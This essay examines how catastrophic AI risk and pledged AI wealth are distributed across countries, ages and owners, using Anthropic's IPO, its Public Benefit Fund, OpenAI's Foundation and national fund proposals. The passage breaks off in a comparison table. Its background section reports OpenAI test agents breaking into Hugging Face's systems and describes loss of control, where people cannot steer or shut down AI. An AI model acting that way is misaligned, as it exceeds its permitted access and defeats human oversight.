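# Who bears the catastrophic risk of AI and who receives its pledged benefits

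## Background: shared risk, private gain and the idea of repayment

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer, whereas older AI programs did one job each. Developers build these systems by deep learning. They run vast amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units to improve the outputs. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and developers still understand little about how their models work internally.

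Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping up costs far more. Anthropic has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China.

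### The catastrophes that builders and outside experts fear

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a global scale, up to human extinction. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, divides this risk into three kinds: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

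The chaos would come from misuse. A small group with an AI system might do harm that once took rare expertise or the resources of a state, for instance by making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

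The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts under the UN General Assembly, uses the term loss of control for cases where an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. This can happen without a malicious user. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities for scenarios with no clear path back to control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the break-in as a case where the conditions that researchers had long warned about came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. People stopped the agents. The panel does not predict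 a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that more capable systems will stay controllable.

Concentration of power is less clearly a catastrophe, because some people stay in control and benefit from it. It counts as one where a government or company with far better AI than anyone else could rule the rest of humanity without needing its consent. Anthropic raised a milder version of this risk in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, writing that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

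In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan adds. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

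Outside estimates vary a great deal, partly because people define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% from centralised power, if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant more than $100 billion in financial damage or more than one million deaths, so a large cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

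These estimates are all opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. But even the lowest is not negligible, because a one in ten thousand chance of an event that kills 800 million people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

### Why economists would call the risk an externality

Suppose a chemical factory stands beside a town of 10,000 people, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its tanks explode and kill everyone in the town. The family that owns the factory has five members, who also live there, and makes a profit of $20 million a year. If each resident would need $5,000 a year to accept the danger, the whole town would need $50 million, which is more than the factory earns. A family that had to pay that sum would buy safer tanks or close down. But nobody makes the family pay, so it weighs the danger to its own five members, worth $25,000 a year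 at the same rate, against $20 million, and keeps the factory open.

The danger to everybody else in the town is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensating them and that market prices do not reflect. The economist Arthur Pigou described the pattern in 1920, and industrial smoke was one of his examples. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, alongside lost jobs and higher electricity prices near data centres.

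Risk and profit are divided more unequally in AI than in the factory. Suppose 10,000 people found, run and staff a laboratory. They are about one in 800,000 of the people alive, so if AI killed everyone, they would account for that share of the deaths, but their share of the laboratory's profits is far larger. The other people at risk also have no say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a trust with no financial stake can elect the majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects. The board therefore has to consider the other people at risk, but they receive neither votes nor payment.

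Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 AI risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. They placed responsibility for dealing with the risks mainly on developers and governments. The 24 risks include privacy loss and fraud, so the ratings are not about catastrophe alone. A developer that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

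The textbook account of externalities may not fit AI. In the standard case the polluter lives upwind and loses nothing, but AI developers would die with everyone else in an extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this as the feature that distinguishes an AI race from ordinary externalities. The paper concludes that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not halt the race, even though the racers share the danger. The same thing could happen in a town with several factories, any one of which could blow it up. An owner who expects the others to keep running faces much the same danger whether or not she shuts her own, so the danger has little effect on her decision and she still has the profit as a reason to keep running. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio complained of this kind of reasoning,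 saying that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race.

Anthropic would answer that its presence makes the race safer. It presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, Ortutay notes. A factory owner with better valves than her rivals could say something similar, and the town may be safer if she draws business away from worse factories. Anthropic's claim is hard to verify from outside, and the company concedes in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, according to Mills. If such a claim is true, it affects how much of the danger the owner is responsible for, but the residents still live next to her tanks.

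The residents may also benefit from the factory, perhaps by buying its fertiliser cheaply. Similarly, hundreds of millions of people use AI systems for work and study. These benefits are real and reach some of the people at risk, but they are not distributed in proportion to the risk. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten used AI when Bengio and colleagues wrote, but a global catastrophe would also affect people who do not use it.

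### Compensation, redistribution and gifts

When the family runs the factory, it chooses to expose other people to a chance of harm. This is a *risk imposition*, even in years when nothing explodes. Every resident is a *risk-bearer*, a person who would be harmed if the catastrophe happened.

*Compensation* is something a payer gives a person to make up for a loss or risk that someone has imposed on them. If the family sends each resident $5,000 every January for being exposed to the risk, the payment is *ex ante*, and the residents keep it whether or not the tanks explode. If the family pays only after an explosion, for the harm itself, the payment is *ex post*.

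Most accident law works ex post, compensating people after they are harmed. This is sensible for small accidents, since most exposures to risk cause no harm. But it requires someone left to compensate and a payer with enough money. An explosion that kills a whole town leaves at best some heirs elsewhere, and human extinction leaves no one. In a catastrophe short of extinction, the payer may run out of money. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anyone who wants AI developers to pay for the largest risks therefore has to think mainly about ex ante payment, made before any harm occurs.

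*Redistribution* moves wealth to make its distribution fairer, regardless of who caused the unfairness. Suppose the government taxes the factory's profits and gives the money to poor households across the country. A poor household in the factory town receives as much as one 500 miles from the tanks, because both receive the money for being poor.

A tax can correct the family's behaviour without compensating anyone. Pigou proposed charging polluters for the costs they impose on others. Faced with a bill of nearly $50 million a year, the family would fix its tanks, even if the treasury spent the proceeds on a motorway. Faivre and Cen therefore separate the corrective purpose of an AI tax from the redistributive one, and note that the revenue does not automatically reach those harmed unless the law reserves it for them. They also doubt that anyone could set a corrective tax precisely, since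 the cost to outsiders is often hard to estimate. The estimates above range from 0.01% to 25%, which suggests how difficult this would be for catastrophic risk.

Now suppose the family leaves the tanks as they are and pays for a museum in another town, out of range of any explosion. The museum is a *gift*, something the giver does not owe the recipient. If the family has only announced the museum, it has made a *pledge*, a public promise, legally binding or not, to give money, shares or services.

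### The question of repayment

The museum may be very good, and the second town may have needed it badly. As long as the family calls it generosity, the people beside the tanks can complain about the tanks, but they cannot say that the museum compensates the wrong people. But if the family, or a newspaper on its behalf, answers their complaint by pointing to the museum, it is fair to ask whether the people who live within range of an explosion are the ones who got the museum.

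AI companies and politicians have pledged to share some of the gains from AI. When someone offers or defends such a pledge as compensation for catastrophic risk, the same question arises of whether it reaches the people at risk. Most pledgers do not describe their pledges that way. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, announced a fund of company shares and cited the company's mission and the instability that AI could cause for workers. But other people can defend a pledge for reasons its maker never gave, and one argument for giving everyone a share of AI's wealth is that everyone carries the risk.

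Whether a payment matches the risk depends on where the risk-bearers live, how well off they are and when they are born. If the factory stood on a border and an explosion would flatten houses on both sides, the family might pay only its fellow citizens, but it would need a reason to leave out the neighbours across the line. For some households $5,000 is a year's income, and for others it is the price of a holiday, so equal payments for equal danger may not be worth the same to the people who get them. A larger payment to the poorer household, though, may start to look like redistribution. Children born in the town in twenty years will live beside the tanks if the tanks are still there, but nobody can pay them today. If the tanks explode next year, those children will never exist, and it is not obvious that anyone would then have owed them anything.

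## Who bears the risk, by country, wealth and age

If AI wiped out humanity, rich and poor people would face the same probability of death. Each country would lose people in proportion to its population, whether or not it had built any AI. India, home to none of the best-known developers, would have more than a sixth of the deaths because it has that share of the world's people. The United States would have about one in 25.

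A lesser catastrophe would kill only some people. A person's chance of surviving a pandemic, a long power cut or an economic collapse depends on their age, their savings, the hospitals nearby and how much their country relies on technology it cannot repair itself.

### Equal chances and unequal losses

Even in an extinction, young people stand to lose more years of life than old people who face the same probability of death. At the death rates of 2020, a 20-year-old Norwegian man could expect to live 61.85 more years and an 80-year-old man 8.74, according to Statistics Norway's *Life expectancy* table. If AI exposed both to a 1% chance of dying soon, each man's expected loss would be 1% of his remaining years, which is 0.62 years (226 days) for the younger man and 0.087 years (32 days) for the older. The younger man's expected loss is about seven times as large. For women, who have 65.15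 and 10.25 years left at those ages, the ratio is a little over six.

The loss also varies by country. An 80-year-old man in Japan or France can expect to live about 10 more years and a woman about 12, but in Nigeria, Niger and Mali both can expect only about five, according to Global Issues' *Living Longer at Age 80* (2026). Poorer countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average years left, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they do not close it.

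One problem with paying people according to the years they stand to lose is that a Nigerian pensioner would get half as much as a French one for the same danger, because poverty has already shortened her life expectancy. Life tables also assume that today's death rates will last. On that assumption, Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* gives a Nigerian baby 55.0 years, compared with 73.8 for the world. If Nigerian health care improves, that baby stands to lose more years than the table suggests.

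Counting only old people's own remaining years probably understates what they would lose if humanity went extinct, because it leaves out the loss of other people. An 80-year-old who dies of a stroke may leave grandchildren behind, but extinction would kill the grandchildren too. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how mortality affects people's patience, draws a similar distinction, in that having children can partly make up for the risk of one's own death but not for the risk of extinction.

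### Catastrophes that spare some people

COVID-19 gives some idea of who would die in an engineered pandemic. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimates that in New York City in spring 2020, the virus killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75. At those rates, and with the Norwegian life table, an infection shortens a 30-year-old man's life by about 11 days on average and an 80-year-old man's by about 150. So in a pandemic like COVID-19, the old lose more than the young, even when the loss is measured in years of life. An engineered virus might affect age groups differently. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed unusually many young adults.

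Poorer countries' young populations protected them from COVID-19, but their weak health systems put them at greater risk. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) first adjusted only for age, sex and existing illness. They predicted that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They called the figures for poorer countries lower bounds because they had started from death rates in countries with advanced health systems. Malawi, for example, had 25 critical care beds for 19 million people, according to *A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges*.

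Studies disagree about whether COVID-19 did more damage in rich or poor countries. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* reports the highest infection and death rates in richer countries, but adds that official figures missed many deaths in poorer ones and that the poorest had the worst access to vaccines. *Global trends in COVID-19 incidence and case fatality rates (2019–2023)* found more cases in rich countries and higher mortality in poor ones. If a future virus killed young and old alike, poorer countries would lose the advantage of their younger populations and still be short of hospital beds, so they would probably fare worse than they did in 2020.

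A cyberattack might hit rich countries first. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and sectors that use less AI, such as farming and hospitality, as less vulnerable. A country where most people farm has fewer systems for such an attack to damage, but it also has less money for repairs and may have to wait for a foreign company to make them.

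*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest argument that poorer countries are more exposed to economic collapse and war. It describes six ways in which AI that does most valuable work as well as people could harm these countries. Many earn export income from cheap labour, for example in telemarketing and IT services. If AI does that work for less, companies in rich countries can stop sending it abroad. Workers in rich countries may lose jobs too, but their governments are more likely to have AI companies to tax. AI weapons could also make wars deadlier, and Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020.

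The paper also warns of lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation and the loss of local cultures. In Myanmar, the share of people online rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and some users spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. The sixth danger, loss of control over AI, threatens rich countries just as much. The other five are predictions, and some describe slow decline that would not count as a catastrophe. But all five build on weaknesses that poorer countries already have, so the harm is unlikely to be spread evenly.

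### What 272 experts said about vulnerability

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for a world that carries on as it is and once for a world with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

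Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Centralised power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order of the top five means little. The experts thought safeguards would make more difference, cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition. Developers and governments could remove that part of the risk at reasonable cost, and leaving other people exposed to it is hard to defend. Even with safeguards, the experts still put the chance at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

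Companies that supply computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, scoring 2 out of 5 on most risks, compared with 4 or 5 for the public and AI users. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

We can learn little from these ratings about how the risk is distributed within the public, because the survey treated the public as one group. A software engineer in Seattle and a farmer in Malawi therefore got the same score. The panel was also poorly placed to judge such differences, since 79% of the experts who gave a region came from North America or Europe, while two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. The survey also defined vulnerability partly by how much people depend on AI, which makes sense for fraud but not for extinction.

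### Exposure and voice

Most people exposed to catastrophic AI risk have few of the ways to push back that a dangerous factory's neighbors usually have. Those neighbors can vote for a council that inspects the factory, sue the owner, or buy a share of the business.

American voters help choose the government with the most direct power over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. French voters have less direct influence through the European Union, which can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, and few companies would give up a market that size. Malawi can pass the same law, but a company that dislikes it would lose little revenue by leaving. Abungu and colleagues note that poorer countries have little bargaining power, and that poverty and conflict take up much of their governments' attention. Even a total ban on AI in Malawi would not protect Malawians from a catastrophe that began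 in a data centre in Virginia.

Lawsuits do little to help before a catastrophe, because courts usually require harm that has already happened. A Malawian who did have a case might need to bring it in an American court. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicine, binding standards and liability protect people who cannot protect themselves. They describe the equivalents for AI as nascent or absent.

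Anyone with a brokerage account and some savings can buy shares. Investors get part of the profit in return for part of the risk, which is more than most people who bear the risk get. But they have little control if the founders keep a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's founders will.

Children would lose the most years of life in a catastrophe, and they have less political say than adults. A ten-year-old boy in Norway can expect to live another 71.7 years, more than twice as long as a man of 50. No country lets children his age vote, and people not yet born have no say at all. Poorer countries have younger populations, so a larger share of their people are children.

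Even people who have a voice may lose influence. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have power today partly because economies and states need their work and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes and votes may lose some of their force. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records Bengio's call for humanity to choose its path with AI collectively, instead of leaving it to competition between companies and countries. A collective choice would give Malawians a say through their government, if it represents them.

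### What people might gain from the gamble

The two Norwegians could also gain from AI. If it led to cures for ageing and disease, both might gain far more years than they now have left. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day.

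His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds a person would live about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. A launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

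This number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three. For the same gain, the 20-year-old Norwegian, who has 62 years left to lose, could accept a risk of up to 24%, and the 80-year-old man, who has fewer than nine, up to 70%.

Hardship also raises the acceptable risk, because Bostrom weights years by their quality. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, 60 years would count as 120, and the acceptable risk would rise from 33% to 67%. People in pain or poverty have more room for such improvement. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, sick and poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch for everyone.

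But a poor person gains only if the treatment reaches her. If she has an even chance of getting the extra 20 years, she can expect 50 years after a successful launch instead of 60, and the highest risk worth accepting drops from 33% to 20%. Bostrom's argument therefore depends, for the poor, on their chance of getting a share, but he leaves aside how countries and individuals would divide the gains.

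Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for a safer system. Let *p* be the risk of a launch today, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ a person's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the danger by two percentage points. The model spreads a person's risk of dying evenly over the years he has left, so the 80-year-old has about an 11% chance of dying during that year, and he should want the launch now. The 20-year-old should want to wait about four years. If the risk starts at 50%, the younger man should wait 13 years, while the older man should still want to go ahead. A real 20-year-old in a rich country has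 less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so he could afford to wait longer than the formula says.

Several of Bostrom's assumptions are open to dispute. He admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and when he accounts for this kind of caution, the best launch date moves later. It also moves later if 70 years count as a full life, a view Bostrom rejects. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Old people may also want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom replies that young people may want an earlier launch to help their grandparents.

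In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says that his analysis, which counts only people who are already alive, does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 96% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so a rise in average life expectancy cannot be enough to justify a launch.

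The comparison with surgery also fails because a patient can refuse an operation, even if the surgeon is right that it is a good bet. The 20-year-old cannot refuse a launch that suits the 80-year-old, and neither can refuse one that suits a developer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher ones. A company's founders could sincerely think a risk is worth taking for themselves when it is too high for everyone else.

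### If the risk is tiny, or waiting costs more lives

Some researchers think the danger of extinction is not worth this much worry. According to Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, publicly disagreed with a 2023 statement that ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and the rest gave a lower chance or no answer.

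If the true chance is one in 10,000, the 20-year-old's expected loss falls from 226 days to about two, and the 80-year-old's to about eight hours. An American's yearly risk of dying on the roads is also roughly one in 10,000. People would still bear a risk that others chose for them, but a small payment might compensate them for it. Even without any risk of extinction, engineered pandemics and cyberattacks would remain a concern, and the poor may be more exposed to them than the rich.

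Imposing the risk could benefit the people who bear it if delay would let many of them die. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose again that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. A year's wait is then worthwhile when the risk is 10%, because it removes a full percentage point. When the risk is 1%, the wait removes only a tenth of a point and loses more lives than it saves. A developer who hurries would then improve the average person's prospects, which makes it harder to argue that the developer owes that person something for the risk.

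Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. Even by Bostrom's calculations, a company that skips the pause because a rival is close behind makes people's prospects worse.

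## Who receives the profits and the pledged money

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its owners are easier to identify than those of most AI developers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the sale. Together, the two American companies have a claim on 28% of Anthropic's future profits. According to Anthropic, pledges to the public good by the company, its founders and its staff total roughly 20% of its shares.

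### Who owns the leading developers

Alongside the public sale, seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and they collect their fees whether or not Anthropic makes a profit for its shareholders. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026.

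Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models to their own customers through marketplaces and keep a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through such marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders should expect no dividends, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing. They therefore gain only if the share price rises. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry a claim on profits but generally no vote. The special share that gives the founders their voting majority has no claim on profits.

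When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. Sales of new shares since then have changed the percentages. Google's AI work belongs to its parent, Alphabet, whose shares anyone can buy. In China, the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

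Some of the profit will go to countries outside the United States. Singapore's GIC and Qatar's state investment fund both bought into Anthropic while it was still private, Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Norway's oil fund owns a little over 1% of several big American technology companies. A Norwegian pensioner therefore has a small indirect stake in AI. But these are some of the richest countries in the world, and they could buy shares because they already had money to invest, unlike governments that struggle to pay for hospital beds.

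Ownership is also concentrated within countries. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no shares can still lose money if AI companies fail. A builder who had never invested in anything could lose her job in a crash. This is an ordinary financial risk, far smaller than a catastrophe, but she would bear it without having shared in the profits.

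### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus. If stockholders approve, the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026). For every $1 trillion the company is worth, that stake is worth $50 billion, or about $6 for each person alive. If divided only among Americans, it would be about $145 each.

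The board may increase the fund's 5% stake by 2% of the shares "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", as Anthropic put it, but it does not have to. The phrase has two possible readings. If each step is half of the baseline, a company that grew to ten times its baseline value would have passed 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41% of it. If each step is a 50% rise on the previous one, the company would have passed only five, and the fund could hold 15%. The smaller figure seems more likely, since few investors would agree to give away two-fifths of a company.

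The money would also be slow to leave the company. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so while the fund holds the shares, Anthropic in effect owns shares in itself. Outsiders receive something only when the fund gives shares away, or sells them and gives away the proceeds. Either transfer would reduce every other shareholder's stake by the same small percentage, whether the shareholder is Amazon, a founder or someone who bought ten shares in November.

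Anthropic says it chose this structure over a standard American charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". That term is broad enough to cover laid-off programmers in Ohio or everyone in Malawi. The company rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, it had not disclosed who would receive support or who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

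Because Anthropic owns the fund, Anthropic's directors have the final say over the money unless they hand that power to someone else. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is financially disinterested, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to elect the other three. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has five seats, and the sitting trustees fill any vacancies.

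This arrangement leaves only part of the decision to people who profit from Anthropic, which is better than leaving them all of it. But the trustees answer mostly to one another, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Neither a Malawian nor an American outside the company can vote on who the trustees are.

### What the founders and staff have promised

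Most of the 20% comes from individuals. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). About half the staff take part. These commitments cover about 15% of the company, and the fund accounts for the other 5%.

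Each donor chooses the cause. A founder with $10 billion who keeps the pledge will give away $8 billion, and she can spend it on malaria nets in Malawi or a new library for her old university. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the pledge as part of a response to job losses and concentrated wealth, a reason that would fit many causes.

Leaving the choice to donors might benefit poor people abroad. Several of Anthropic's early employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that favours saving lives cheaply and working on catastrophic risks. A donor with those views might send most of her money to Africa, which no American politician is likely to do with a national fund. But the people she helped would depend on her opinions and would have no say if she changed her mind.

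### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. The stake is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's because the Foundation is a nonprofit, which must use its assets for charitable purposes and answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation also appoints the company's board.

The Foundation has announced that it will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the dangers of AI. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full amount would take 25 years. An earlier programme gave $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each.

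The two larger purposes could benefit people anywhere. A new treatment discovered in California can save a patient in Lagos if she can afford it. Work on AI resilience includes defences against engineered pandemics, so it bears directly on catastrophic risk. This work is closer to prevention than to compensation. If it succeeds, everyone at risk will be safer, and there will be less risk to compensate them for.

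The restructuring removed the limits on what OpenAI's investors could earn. The nonprofit Foundation gave up its right to any profit beyond those limits and received an ordinary shareholding instead. OpenAI had set the limits when it first took outside investment in 2019. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could bring back no more than $1 billion.

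Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the limits would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, while its 26% share would now give it $130 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion now. The nonprofit can also receive extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow that gap somewhat.

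So the nonprofit is better off if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary company, and worse off if OpenAI earns more than any company in history. In the second case, AI would probably have taken over much of human work, and people would most need a share of the profits. Altman defended the change by saying that the limits made sense when a single company might have dominated AI, but not when many companies compete.

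### Schemes for a national share

In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. People who own no shares would then benefit when AI makes companies more valuable. OpenAI did not name a sum and left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from.

News reports have also described an offer to give the US government a 5% stake. Unless Congress passed a law reserving the income from that stake for citizens, the government could use it like any other public money, for example to cut taxes or fund the military.

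Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a much larger share. On 1 June 2026 he proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, as Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). His bill would give the public a 50% stake in leading AI companies. For each $1 trillion of company value, that stake would be worth $500 billion, or nearly $1,500 per American. To last, the fund would have to pay this out gradually. If it spent 4% a year, each American would get about $58 a year per trillion. Anthropic pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell some of its Anthropic shares to raise even that.

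Unlike a pledge, the bill would force the companies to pay if Congress passed it. Sanders has mostly argued that workers will lose their jobs to AI and a few billionaires will get richer. He has also warned that humans could lose control of AI, which makes him unusual among people who want its profits shared.

Elon Musk says that in 2027 he will give every child in America one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026). Rich and poor children would get the same amount. Children stand to lose the most years of life in a catastrophe, so they are a reasonable group to pay, but only about 3% of the world's children live in the United States.

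The main pledges and proposals compare as follows.

| Scheme | Size | Legal force | Who chooses the recipients | Who is eligible | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, plus up to 2% for each 50% rise in value | Subject to stockholder approval; increases at the board's discretion | Anthropic, as the fund's owner | Undecided | The company's mission, with job loss as an example |
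| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth | Personal promise | Each founder | Any cause a founder picks | Job loss and concentrated wealth |
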